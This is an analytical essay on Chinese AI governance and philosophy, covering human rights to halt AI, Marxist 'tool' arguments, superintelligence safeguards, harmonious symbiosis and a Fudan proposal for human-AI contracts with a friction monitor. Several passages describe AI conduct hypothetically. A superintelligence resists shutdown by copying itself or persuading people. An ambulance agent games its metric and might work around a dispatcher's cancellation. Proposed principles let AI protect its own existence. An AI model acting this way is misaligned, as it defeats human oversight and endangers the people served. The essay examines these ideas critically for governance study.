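The fairness example rests on a mistranslation. The quotation comes from an English version, on a China Daily website, of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The translator added "as much as possible" where the Chinese original calls for eliminating bias and discrimination (消除偏见和歧视). The translator also made some passages stricter. In the English version, stealing personal data "should be strictly prohibited", but the Chinese verb is only 反对, "oppose". The transparency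 example is sound, because the Chinese text also calls for continuous improvement, and includes a "gradually" that the translator left out.

The European expert group's guidelines were also voluntary, despite wording such as "must be fair". In 2021 a company could ignore them as freely as it could ignore the Chinese principles.

Fung and Etienne also compare the two lists in a table. They pair "safe and controllable" with the EU's "technical robustness and safety", and "tolerance and sharing" with the EU's "human agency and oversight", though the latter two have little in common. This suggests that the larger difference in 2019 was in content, since the EU's requirement about human oversight had no real equivalent in the Chinese list.

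The Ethical Norms supplied one in September 2021. Article 3(4) says that people have the rights "at any time" and that AI is "always" under human control, with none of the softening phrases that Fung and Etienne noticed. Other articles use the softer style. Article 12 calls for gradual progress, and Article 13 says developers should "strive" (努力) for fairness. Fung and Etienne's description of the wording therefore fits the qualities that systems should have, but not the powers that people should hold.

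Two of their broader claims also need qualifying. They write that the Chinese guidelines protect people against companies and assume trust in the state. This fits the 2019 text well, but Article 7 of the Norms prohibits those who manage AI, including people who make policy and regulations, from misusing their power in ways that harm people's rights. It provides no way to complain, however. They also describe the Chinese approach as concerned with what AI is doing now rather than what it might become. Yet the eighth of the principles they studied calls for continuing research into the risks of more advanced AI, and the Beijing drafters explicitly mentioned superintelligence.

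The contrast mostly disappears when we look beyond ethics guidelines. For the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9% of China's regulatory approaches. Du describes China's model as one of binding law and central planning. These counts of what documents contain do not measure how strict the laws are, but they fit what happened after 2021, when China wrote binding rules for one kind of service after another. Fung and Etienne partly expected this, as they thought China was unlikely to regulate AI broadly before people used it widely but would act on particular harms.

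### Three cases

A person may have the right to stop an AI system but be unable to do so. Three examples show how much Article 3(4) leaves to other rules.

Suppose a shopper is tired of an app that uses their past purchases to decide what to show them. This is the easiest case, because a binding rule backs up the right to refuse. Article 17 of the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms requires platforms to offer either an option that does not rely on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off (China Briefing, *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*). Four government bodies are responsible for the rules. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) reports that the final text added the industry ministry and others to the internet regulator.

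*算法推荐终于可关闭* ("Recommendation algorithms can finally be turned off"), a Chinese commentary on the rules, reports a test of the switches on the shopping app Taobao and on Zhihu. Many popular apps put the switch on their settings page, so users can exercise their right if they know about it and look for the switch.

Customers can stop the platform from using their own profiles, but it still has to put its products in some order, and it continues to make personal recommendations to everyone else. That seems reasonable, since one customer should not be able to change the shop for millions of others. Merchants have less choice, because a seller whose goods drop in the rankings cannot opt out of the algorithm without leaving the platform. Only the company can halt the whole system, either by choice or on a regulator's orders.

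A hospital might use a program that monitors the heartbeat and breathing of intensive-care patients and alerts a nurse when something is wrong. Because it has the program, the hospital keeps fewer nurses on the ward at night. If someone turns the program off, a patient could stop breathing without anyone noticing.

Taken literally, Article 3(4) lets the patient, a visitor, the nurse and the manufacturer's technician all halt the program at any time, since they are all human, and it does not rank them. The patient has the strongest claim to refuse a service, but may be unconscious, and the program may be monitoring other people too. The nurse can reach the switch, but can safely use it only if somebody else is free to watch the patients. Whether anyone is free depends on the hospital's managers, who may not be on site.

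The nurse needs a way to hand over the work. A right to suspend the system is better here than a right to terminate it, because the nurse can restart the program once the problem is over. It also helps that suppliers should have emergency plans and be ready to assist (Article 17 of the Norms), and that users should learn how to handle emergencies (Article 22). The EU's phrase "safe state" is closer to the problem, but a monitor may have no safe state unless a person takes over. A sensible rule would give the decision to the clinical staff on duty and require the hospital to keep enough of them there. Patients could still refuse the monitor when they agree to treatment.

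A shopkeeper uses a software agent to order stock from a wholesaler's website. One night it misreads the sales figures and starts ordering hundreds of boxes of umbrellas.

Under the 2026 opinions, the shopkeeper is the user and has the final say. But stopping the agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed, and the shopkeeper may not see them until morning. The wholesaler also has an interest in stopping the agent, especially if the agent is overloading its website. But the wholesaler is not the agent's user, so the sixth point of the opinions gives it no say. It can block the shopkeeper's account, but the agent may carry on at another wholesaler's site. The company that runs the agent in its data centre could stop it completely, but may not know that anything is wrong.

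Article 3(4) would give all three parties the right to halt the agent. This goes too far in the wholesaler's case, because a business could then switch off any customer's agent that bargained too well. It would be better for each party to control what belongs to them. The shopkeeper can authorise the agent to spend the shop's money, but cannot authorise it to act freely on the wholesaler's computers. The opinions require agents to stay within what their user has authorised and to obey the law, but do not specify how the owner of another system can set limits.

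The opinions also propose a registry of agents with digital identities, which would let the wholesaler identify whose agent it was dealing with. Sinocism's translation also mentions tools to detect, block and recover from (恢复) an agent's improper behaviour, and these might reverse the orders. Most of this is still a plan for research and development.

For now, the most useful controls are those that people set in advance. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts, whom it does not name, think people can control agents by limiting their computing power, credit and access, and by having a way to shut them down. A spending limit would help the shopkeeper more than a stop button, because the limit works while the shopkeeper is asleep.

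## Is AI only a tool? The argument over the human subject

Spending caps and stop buttons make sense if an AI agent is a machine that somebody owns and can switch off. Many Chinese Marxists argue for an instrumental view (工具论), in which AI is and will remain a tool, so questions about controlling it are questions about the people who own and use it. Critics reply that AI could become a subject itself, or could change people so deeply that the word "tool" no longer describes it. Most writers on both sides want to protect people's status as subjects, but they disagree about what threatens it.

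### The instrumental view, premise by premise

Yuan Wei (2021), in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: Ruling or Serving Humanity?"), gives an unusually full statement of the view. Yuan teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University, and the article appeared in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature. With a few additions by later writers, the argument has five steps:

1. People make tools to extend their own labour, and AI is one of these tools.
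2. AI has no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility.
3. Only a being that has these could rule people.
4. AI therefore cannot rule people, and its dangers come from how people use it.
5. How people use it depends mainly on who owns it and what they produce for.

Yuan never states the third step outright, but he relies on it when discussing people who fear that AI will rule over us. In his view, they assume that AI is a human being with superior abilities, and the fear disappears once we see that it is not human.

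The argument starts with Karl Marx's idea of objectification (对象化), that people's knowledge and skill take lasting form in the things they make. Yuan thinks this is as true of AI as of a steam engine. He calls AI "machine 2.0" because it can replace some mental work as well as physical work.

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, made a similar argument in *Red Flag Manuscripts* in June 2026. He described a large model as a statistical system that compresses data, extracts patterns and makes predictions, and placed it in history as a new instrument of production. He wrote that however ingenious the algorithms and however large the computing clusters, AI is still materialised labour and an extension of human intellect. An almost identical sentence appeared a month later in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, in a commentary published under the pen name Wen Ping (2026),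 *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"). The repetition suggests that the sentence is a standard formula in Party theory rather than a conclusion two scholars reached independently.

For the second step, Yuan relies on the Marxist idea of practice (实践), the deliberate activity by which people change the world and, in doing so, themselves. Marx wrote that even the worst architect has one advantage over the best bee, which is that the architect plans the building before starting work. Yuan argues that AI has no such plan. Older AI systems follow rules that people wrote. Newer ones learn, but Yuan regards this learning as an indirect way of carrying out instructions, because the algorithm determines from the start how the system learns and within what limits.

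Yuan adds that AI has no needs, not even hunger, and does not understand what it is doing. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In the same way, he says, AlphaGo beat a Go champion without knowing that it was playing Go.

Part of Yuan's argument is now out of date. Yuan wrote that AI cannot create anything new and needs a new algorithm whenever it leaves the setting it was built for. Yang Jianlei, who shares his conclusion, credits current models with a strong ability to generalise and an early ability to make scientific discoveries. He writes that machines have changed from tools that passively carry out orders into "active" agents that perceive, decide and collaborate. He bases the second step on AI's lack of independent consciousness, value judgement and moral responsibility,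 rather than on limits to its ability.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun address whether AI must always lack consciousness in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"). They appeal to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. If functionalism is right, silicon could in principle support features of consciousness as well as brain tissue does. They also argue that systems like ChatGPT cannot, in principle, achieve general intelligence. Yuan's points about the architect and the Go champion describe how machines differ from people, but do not refute functionalism.

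The last step in Yuan's argument is economic. Under capitalism, he argues, owners use AI to make profits, so it puts people out of work and widens the gap between rich and poor. Companies sell private data, and rival states build intelligent weapons. He thinks this is the real basis for the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. Under socialism, he argues, the same machines would give everyone more free time. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("AI's Role in Civilisation and the Paradox of Its Development"), draws the same contrast from Marx's *Capital*. Liu argues that AI greatly strengthens people as subjects, but private owners use it to compete with each other, and people end up enslaved to things. He proposes public ownership as the remedy.

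### Control over owners and uses

In the instrumental view, controlling AI means controlling the people who own it and what they use it for. Yuan would do this by changing the economic system. Wang Xiaowei, who also wrote for *Red Flag Manuscripts*, wants technology to be controlled by society and by "associated producers", Marx's term for workers who run production together. Wen Ping's proposals are closer to ordinary regulation and include laws on data and algorithms, ethics review from research to use, penalties for companies, and public education so that people can question what an algorithm recommends.

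A similar view also appears outside Marxist writing. *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), a 2016 essay on the website of the Chinese magazine People's Tribune, argued that a machine can get out of control only in the way that an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can. Its main concern was that a few people might use technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity.

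This approach deals with harms that a stop button cannot. If a company replaces its staff with software that works perfectly, giving everyone the right to halt the software at any time would not be a sensible answer. The questions are who gets the savings and what happens to the staff, which Marxists have long written about.

Yuan's claim that socialism removes the major risks and gives China an unmatched advantage is the weak part of his argument. He gives no evidence for it from Chinese AI systems. Private companies such as Tencent and Alibaba build much of China's AI, so by Yuan's own reasoning their profit motive should cause some of the same harm there. Wen Ping is more worried. He warns that people become "data nodes" when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities and ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. He also wants to return technology to its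 place as a tool, which implies that it can stop being one.

Wang Xiaowei is even further from the view that AI is only a tool. He points out that Marx never treated technology merely as a way of working more efficiently. Gunpowder destroyed the class of knights, and steam engines reorganised industry. Wang thinks AI is changing how people understand themselves, because they increasingly confide in it and leave writing and judgement to it. He still wants people to control technology together, but he does not think we can judge how deeply AI will affect us by calling it a tool.

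### Zhao Tingyang on machines that revise their own rules

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks AI could one day end human history. He published an essay on the near and distant worries about AI in *Philosophical Trends* in 2018, and Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, introduced it to English readers. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

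Zhao's near-term worries are unemployment, people becoming estranged from each other, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars. Yuan would recognise most of these, although Zhao thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology. Their main disagreement is over Zhao's long-term worry, superintelligence. Yuan quotes Zhao's warning that AI could bring an irreversible change of regime (变天), and offers his own article partly as a reply.

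In *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, Zhao (2019) argues that a machine becomes a threat if it can reflect on its own system, not by being very capable. It would then know how to remake that system with new rules. If it also invented a language as powerful as human language, it could do whatever it wanted.

The reasoning seems to be that an ordinary program, however fast, works within rules that people gave it. A machine that could think about those rules could also reject them, including a rule that it must obey people. Adding more rules would not help, so the choice is whether to build such a machine at all.

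Ding reports that Zhao thinks superintelligence would be safe only under three conditions. The first is a device, like a bomb inside the system, that destroys an AI if it tries to modify its own programming. The second is practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines have no reason to fight over it. The third is global political cooperation, which Zhao thinks limits on AI would require. He has long argued for a world order based on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

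The bomb is the most concrete of these, but it would be difficult to design. AI systems learn by changing their internal settings, and companies increasingly use AI to write software. The device would have to distinguish a forbidden change from normal learning and authorised updates, which is harder than detecting that something has changed. Every such system would also need the device, since one developer who left it out could undo everyone else's precautions. The political condition therefore matters more than it may first appear.

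Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The Mind of AI and Its Limits"), also objects that Zhao only defines human self-consciousness and does not explain how an AI could acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes testing whether a system's ranking of what it values, including itself and its goals, is consistent. For example, if it puts A above B and B above C, it should put A above C. Researchers could measure this, but the test may be too easy to pass. A chess program ranks moves consistently, and few people think it is conscious.

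Zhao's broader idea, the "ontological event", does not depend on machine consciousness. He introduced the term in 2022 for something that begins a new kind of problem and gives human life and thought a new starting point. A year later he revised the definition to mean an event large enough to change the structure of civilisation and the way people exist, whether it begins with a technology, a system of ideas, an institution or a belief. He uses the related phrase "upgrade of existence" (存在的升级) for an invention that makes a new kind of life possible.

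By Zhao's revised definition, AI could be both a tool and an ontological event. Wang Xiaowei makes nearly the same point with the example of gunpowder. The definition is therefore a good objection to calling AI "only" a tool, but not to Yuan's claim that AI has no purposes of its own. It is also hard to apply because it gives no measure of how large a change must be.

### Yang Qingfeng on continuity, levels and tools

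Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, criticizes the account of technical progress behind the tool view. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, describes the common belief that AI develops smoothly from narrow AI, which does particular tasks, to general AI, which can do any intellectual task that people can, and finally to superintelligence. In this account, machines imitate people, catch up with them and then overtake them, but at each stage they are only better tools. The article appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, so it reached readers well outside the philosophy of technology.

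This matters for control because smooth progress would let people extend methods that work on today's AI to tomorrow's. Yang thinks this may fail. He compares AI's development to a rock that has cracks but has not yet split, and he identifies three:

- Technological: AI changes from a tool into an agent that acts.
- Philosophical: AI becomes a source of knowledge, some of it unlike anything that people could learn through their own bodies.
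- Ontological: AI changes the way people exist, or threatens their existence.

His main example of the first is RT-2, a robot control model from Google DeepMind trained on records of robot movements and on images and text from the internet. It could handle unfamiliar objects and follow commands that were not in its robot training data. When it also reasoned in steps, it could choose an object to use as a makeshift hammer. Yang sees this as a sign that machines are acquiring a degree of subjectivity, and even as a path towards machine consciousness.

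The example shows that a machine can choose a means to an end, but not that it is conscious. Yuan could say that RT-2 was still carrying out the purpose of the person who wanted something hit. Yang presents the article as speculation about possible futures and does not try to prove that superintelligence is achievable.

A better argument is that the tool view confuses what is true with what ought to be true. The computer scientist Li Fei-Fei says that AI assists and people lead, but Yang replies that this is partly a recommendation. If people depend on AI far more than they should, the statement no longer describes them. The titles of the Marxist essays support his point. "Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans" is a demand that Wen Ping thinks people must work to meet.

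Yang also asks what would happen if people tried to switch off a superintelligence. We can throw away a broken hammer without having to justify ourselves to it, but a superintelligence might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or try to talk us out of it. Yang thinks a "Gödel bomb", apparently the kind of device Zhao proposed, could fail. He would prefer an AI that regards human beings as its highest purpose and switches itself off when asked, as a person might make a sacrifice, though people would then be relying on the machine's goodwill.

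At the end of the article, Yang goes further and suggests that people may have no choice but to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God when he offered up his son. This is hard to reconcile with human control in any sense discussed so far. If the dangers are as serious as Yang thinks, they seem to be a reason not to build superintelligence.

Some scholars dismiss superintelligence as industry storytelling. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas"), Yang Qingfeng (2026) agrees that such stories do real harm, but says that focusing on this harm distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

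He also led a team that extended the criticism to risk policy. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind most work on AI risk: that AI develops continuously, that we can rank it by levels, and that it is a tool. As a remedy, they propose a kind of contract between people and AI.

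They object to risk levels because regulators have to sort risks in advance, while AI's risks depend on the setting and may emerge only during use. They also point out that the EU has had trouble producing technical standards for high-risk AI on time. But that is weak evidence, because standards can be late for many reasons unrelated to how AI develops.

The team's main example of levels is a scheme from Google DeepMind. The Chinese edition of their report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, describes it as a single scale on which AI rises from a tool to a "master". The English edition corrects this, describing separate scales for capability and independence. The separation answers part of the team's criticism, because a scale of independence measures something people can control. They can closely supervise a very capable system or give a weak one too much freedom.

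The team challenge the assumption that AI is only a tool with the case of a 36-year-old American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and killed himself two months later. His father sued Google. The team argue that long interaction with the chatbot had reshaped the man's feelings and judgement, so neither a technical fault nor his own psychology explains his death. If so, the case is a problem for the tool view, which assumes that people bring their own goals and use tools to achieve them. One case cannot show how often this happens. A Marxist might also point out that companies can profit from users who grow attached to their products.

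### An agent that chooses its own means

To compare the two sides in a simpler case, suppose a private ambulance company tells an AI agent to reduce patients' average wait and lets it choose the method. Of every 100 calls, 90 come from a town and 10 from outlying villages. Patients in the town wait 10 minutes and those in the villages wait 20, so the average is 11 minutes.

The agent moves most of the ambulances into the town. Patients there now wait 8 minutes, but villagers wait 30. The average wait has fallen to 10.2 minutes, so the agent has done what it was told. But its plan puts villagers' lives at risk, and nobody at the company chose that plan or perhaps even noticed it.

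Yuan is right that the agent wanted nothing and that its managers chose a bad measure of success. His point about instructions is less helpful, because even if the algorithm determines everything the agent can do, the people who built or bought it may not know what it will do. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues point out that once a system breaks down tasks, chooses methods and adapts to its surroundings, a single instruction no longer fully determines its behaviour.

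To test the claim about ownership, suppose the city takes over the ambulances and nobody makes a profit, but the agent keeps the same goal. It will find the same plan. Yuan accepts that some risks would remain under socialism, but his example is people using AI to attack each other, which isn't happening here, and he thinks such risks are easy to deal with. Public ownership might help if it gave villagers a say in how the service measures success, but they would still need someone to check the agent's work.

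Zhao's theory does not fit the case either. The agent is not reflecting on its rules or trying to change them, so his bomb would not go off. Yang Qingfeng would say that the agent has stopped being a mere tool, but this does not help the city decide what to do. The city would do better to require separate figures for town and villages, set a maximum wait for everyone, and have a dispatcher approve large changes.

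The shutdown problem could arise even here. If a dispatcher tried to cancel the plan, an agent with enough access might work around the order because cancelling would raise the average. The agent would only need to treat the dispatcher as another obstacle to its goal, which requires neither fear nor consciousness.

### The Marxist reply and the disputed premise

Marxists can accept that AI acts more independently than older machines. Deng Jia (2025), in *数字文明主体性的理论审视* ("A Theoretical Examination of Subjectivity in Digital Civilisation"), writes that technology is becoming more autonomous and more like people, and that the boundary between the two is blurring. But Deng, who teaches at the Central Party School, traces the crisis of the human subject to capital. She argues that once companies use a new technology to increase their capital, data become more important than the people they describe,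 and things come to dominate people.

This reply is reasonable in the case of the ambulances. The agent had only the freedom that people gave it. They decided to judge the service by its average and to do without a dispatcher's approval, and they may have done both to save money. Anyone who studied only the agent would miss these decisions. However, the reply explains why the agent had so much freedom but not how to limit it. Deng's own programme includes regulation of technology alongside institutional reform and better values.

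So the two sides could agree about ownership and still disagree about the third step, that only a being with a mind of its own could rule people. Zhao is closer to Yuan on this than he seems, because both connect the danger of AI rule with self-consciousness. But Yuan thinks a machine can never be self-conscious, and Zhao thinks one might be. Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, because there is no accepted test for machine consciousness.

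Yang Qingfeng and colleagues reject the third step, at least for existing AI. They describe Gemini as an algorithm with no consciousness or capacity for responsibility, but still think it changed how a man lived and died. The ambulance agent supports their view. The 2016 essay also supports it, unintentionally, because a dam that bursts is out of control although it has no mind. People can lose control of something that has no interests, and Yuan's argument does not exclude this, though he may be right that AI cannot rule people as one class rules another, with interests of its own.

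Marxists could give up the third step without giving up their analysis of ownership, and some seem willing to. In *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Era"), Wang Xingfu (2025), a scholar of Marxism at Fudan, treats AI's autonomy as a separate dimension from how closely people and machines work together. Wang Yaqi (2026), in *基于马克思的"机器体系"叙事逻辑建构智能时代新型人机关系*, starts from Marx's account of machinery and still calls AI an artefact, but accepts that its intelligence brings uncertainties and risks. Others have abandoned the tool view entirely. Sun Kaiqi (2026), writing in the journal that published Yuan's article, wants to base AI governance on a balance between two subjects, one human and one artificial.

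## Harmonious symbiosis and contracts between people and AI

Sun Kaiqi suggests that AI could become a second subject beside human beings. If it did, the two would need a way to live together. One proposal is harmonious symbiosis (和谐共生), which holds that people and AI should adapt to each other and that human beings are not the sole measure of what is good. A team at Fudan University has recently gone further and designed a kind of contract between people and AI.

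The word 共生 (gongsheng) comes from biology, where it describes organisms that need each other to live. Song Bing, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, traces its modern philosophical meaning to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, according to Noema's *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*.

### Zeng Yi's case against human-centred ethics

Zeng Yi, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, included in them a call for "optimizing symbiosis" (优化共生) between people and AI. In an interview that Zhu quotes, he called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted". He thinks they describe people's relations with nature badly and would no longer fit if AI became self-conscious or a moral agent.

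Zeng does not spell out every step, but seems to reason as follows. Today's principles, like a product standard, list the qualities an AI system should have and leave its makers to supply them. An AI that was a moral agent could judge whether a rule was fair, and might see little reason to follow one justified only by its benefit to human beings. People could also treat such an agent well or badly and would have duties towards it, so Zeng concludes that they need to change as well.

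He does not think this has happened yet. In an interview on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he described three roles AI could play: a tool, a partner or "quasi-member" of society, and an enemy. He expects it to remain a tool in the short term. In a later lecture, which Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* summarises, he said the outcome depends less on technical progress than on how people choose to build AI now.

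Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, turned the idea into 22 principles: eleven for advanced AI, six for people and five for both. They separate "machine intelligence", which has no life and includes nearly all current AI, from general AI and superintelligence, which they define as living. Towards living AI, people should:

- treat it as they would want it to treat them
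- respect its privacy, as long as this does not endanger people
- leave it to survive as a group, unless it poses an extreme risk to human existence
- check the systems they help to build, and write laws for a society with new kinds of member

In return, AI should not harm people or stand by while they come to harm. It may protect its own existence if this endangers nobody, unless it breaks the law and a legal decision goes against it. These rules resemble Asimov's Three Laws, except that AI has no general duty to follow human orders. It has to obey the law and respect people's choices. Legislatures and courts would therefore hold most of the control, and individual users would have much less than under the Ethical Norms of 2021.

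Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Zeng, Lu and Sun expect a superintelligence to exceed people in empathy and altruism because it would exceed them in every mental ability. But the ability to understand how others feel does not supply the motive to care about them, as confidence tricksters show. Zeng, Lu and Sun also warn that if people cannot live in harmony with other species, new forms of intelligence are less likely to live in harmony with people. An AI trained on human writing might pick up our habits, but that writing also includes our arguments against them.

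A more serious problem is that they recommend building conscious AI, on the grounds that a system with true understanding can make safer decisions. If conscious AI has a claim to privacy and survival, creating it makes AI harder to inspect and switch off. Inspectors might have to look inside a system to find out whether it was dangerous, but the privacy principle would require them to know this before looking. People could avoid the conflict by not building conscious AI, an option the principles do not consider.

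### Does tradition make China calmer about AI?

Song argues in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that China's philosophical traditions help explain why there has been less panic about AI there than in the West. None of the three main schools puts human beings at the top of the universe. Confucians and Daoists inherited from the *Book of Changes* a picture of heaven, earth and humanity as parts of one order, in which people do well by following nature. Buddhists teach that all sentient beings are equal. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be one more creature with greater powers than ours.

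Song adds that the *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal, which may make an uncertain future less frightening. All three schools also stress self-cultivation. Many of the philosophers she describes therefore think people should examine their own conduct first, because irresponsible people will not create moral AI.

But Song points out that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature can be a reason to guide or even suppress it.

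Song's essay is a useful account of what three traditions teach, but there is little evidence that it explains Chinese attitudes. According to *Context and Inquiry*, the essay came from a project of 18 months of discussions among philosophers, which led to a Chinese book in February 2020. The Berggruen Institute's contents list includes a chapter by Zeng Yi on a harmonious society of humans and AI. Zeng's views and Song's are therefore not independent evidence of what people in China think.

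Song's own qualifications weaken the explanation further. She writes that human-centred thinking is still common in a rapidly industrialising China, and that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because care robots threaten the family ties that Confucianism is built on. She also notes that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will surpass people. That doubt would be enough to keep them calm whatever they thought of Daoism, and it could fade as AI improves. Marxists like Yuan Wei are calm for nearly the opposite of the reason Song gives, because they put human beings at the centre and regard AI as a tool.

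The same traditions can be used to explain both hostility to machines and ease with them, so they do not explain either very well. Big Think objects that early members of the schools Song relies on often condemned machines. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, for instance, a gardener refuses a device for drawing water because people who use machines end up with machine-like hearts. In Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, a Professor Zhang disputes the popular belief that Daoism and Confucianism held back Chinese technology, pointing to the many inventions of the Han, Tang and other dynasties.

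It is also unclear whether people in China are especially calm about AI. Big Think mentions studies in which China scores high on acceptance of robots and low on fear of AI, but Mao and Shi-Kupfer found a good deal of worry and ambivalence in Chinese online posts. In March 2026, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* introduced an interview with an engineer by noting growing concern about AI agents.

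Song could reply that she was describing a tendency among philosophers and comparing it with the West, not claiming that nobody in China worries. That more modest claim may well be right. To test it, researchers would need to ask people in several countries the same questions and check whether those who hold Buddhist or Daoist beliefs are less worried than their neighbours.

### How "harmony" left the UNESCO text

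Zeng had a chance to put harmonious symbiosis into an international agreement. In November 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, decided to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics. In March 2020 it set up an expert group that included Zeng. The group finished its first draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), in May. Government experts then negotiated the draft in two sessions, in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021).

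Zhu, citing Tian, reports that Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as one of the core values. Some Asian and African experts and government representatives supported him, but others could not accept the term "harmony" or the phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体). Zhu does not give their reasons. The latter phrase is a Chinese foreign policy slogan and appears in the second paragraph of China's Global AI Governance Initiative, so some governments may have objected to its origin as much as to its meaning.

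All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under the heading the negotiators settled on, "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", the Recommendation describes each person as part of a larger whole that thrives only when its parts do. Paragraph 24 adds that AI must not threaten coexistence between humans, other living beings and the natural environment.

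Tian reports that experts from various countries regarded this as a real step towards including non-Western values. That is fair with regard to nature, but the Recommendation leaves out Zeng's more unusual idea that people should learn to live with AI as a partner. Paragraph 24 protects people and nature from AI and does not list AI among the things that coexist. Elsewhere, the Recommendation tells states not to give AI systems legal personality, and it leaves people to decide whether to hand over control, even in limited cases. The member states accepted part of Zeng's criticism of human-centred ethics but still treated AI as something that people use and are responsible for.

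### From alignment to contract

The Fudan report of July 2026, by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, discusses the relationship that UNESCO left out. The team had already rejected the assumption that AI is only a tool. They now argue that value alignment (价值对齐), or making AI's goals and conduct fit human values, is also insufficient if it runs only from people to machines. They want to move towards "co-contracting" (共契), in which people and AI both help to revise the rules.

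One reason is that people disagree about values. Yang and colleagues think a system that has learned a single set of values will break down when those values conflict. If people from different cultures rated theft and abortion, their ratings of theft might form one cluster, which would suggest a shared moral view, while their ratings of abortion might form two. Aligning AI with "human values" on abortion would then mean imposing one group's view on the other.

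The team's other argument is that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep obeying people much weaker than itself. If people put it in a cage, the cage might soon open or become superintelligent itself. A contract would not be perfectly secure either, because a superintelligence could reinterpret every line. The team reply that a contract is valuable because the parties can revise it.

They call their proposal "intelligent contract ethics" (智能契约伦理). The term is easy to confuse with "smart contracts" (智能合约), which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction automatically once certain conditions are met. They reject smart contracts as a model because these programs cannot interpret ordinary language and leave no room for judgement.

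Yang and colleagues prefer to start from political philosophy. Thomas Hobbes argued that people give up some of their natural freedom to a ruler in order to escape a war of all against all. They call this a negative contract, since a party that joins out of fear may leave once it becomes strong. They want a positive contract, made for the sake of a good life. The Chinese edition attributes this idea to John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

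The team also draw on the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea that morality rests on what people owe each other, and that we may blame those who fail to provide it. Under the contract, the public could blame an AI system that discriminates or invades privacy, as well as the investors, developers and companies behind it. This is the most practical part of the theory, because investors and companies can pay compensation and change their behaviour.

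### How the dynamic contract works

The team describe a five-stage procedure. They have published sample code and a three-year plan that begins with sectors such as hospitals and finance, but no trial results.

**Monitoring.** A neural network, "System 1", continuously watches the stream of data passing between people and the AI.

The team uses "ethical friction" to mean a situation that the existing rules do not cover well. System 1 detects it by comparing the model in use with a reference model that represents ideal performance. It also uses two public datasets as a starting template. Together they contain about 330,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two AI answers.

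For each piece of incoming text, both models receive a score called a loss, which is higher the less they expected that text. System 1 adds up the differences:

F = Σ (loss of the model in use − loss of the reference model)

If F goes above a threshold that people have set, System 1 stops the automatic process and asks for an audit.

**Isolating the conflict.** "System 2", which works with symbolic logic, then examines the rules that clash. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false, and a contradiction is disastrous in it because any conclusion whatever follows from one. A system that accepted both "open the door" and "do not open the door" could in principle justify anything. A four-valued logic prevents this by adding two more values. For the statement "the system should open the door", they would work like this:

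| Value | What the rules say about opening the door |
|---|---|
| True | A rule requires it and none forbids it |
| False | A rule forbids it and none requires it |
| Both | One rule requires it and another forbids it |
| None | No rule covers it |

System 2 labels the conflict "Both" and tries to prove that the two rules are equivalent at the level of some higher goal. If it cannot, it suspends the decision.

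A small language model translates the conflict into ordinary language for human deliberation by a standing ethics committee. The committee includes philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public, and its ruling is final.

**Updating the contract.** The system adds the ruling to its rules as a new axiom, which it can apply to later cases.

Friction detection is the weakest stage. F measures how surprising a text is, not how morally difficult it is. Suppose the reference model gives the next word a probability of 50% and the model in use gives it 25%. With natural logarithms, the losses are about 0.69 and 1.39, a difference of 0.69. The sample code has a threshold of 0.5, so this one word would trigger an audit, even if it was only an unusual surname. The team could raise this example threshold, but they would then miss more real conflicts.

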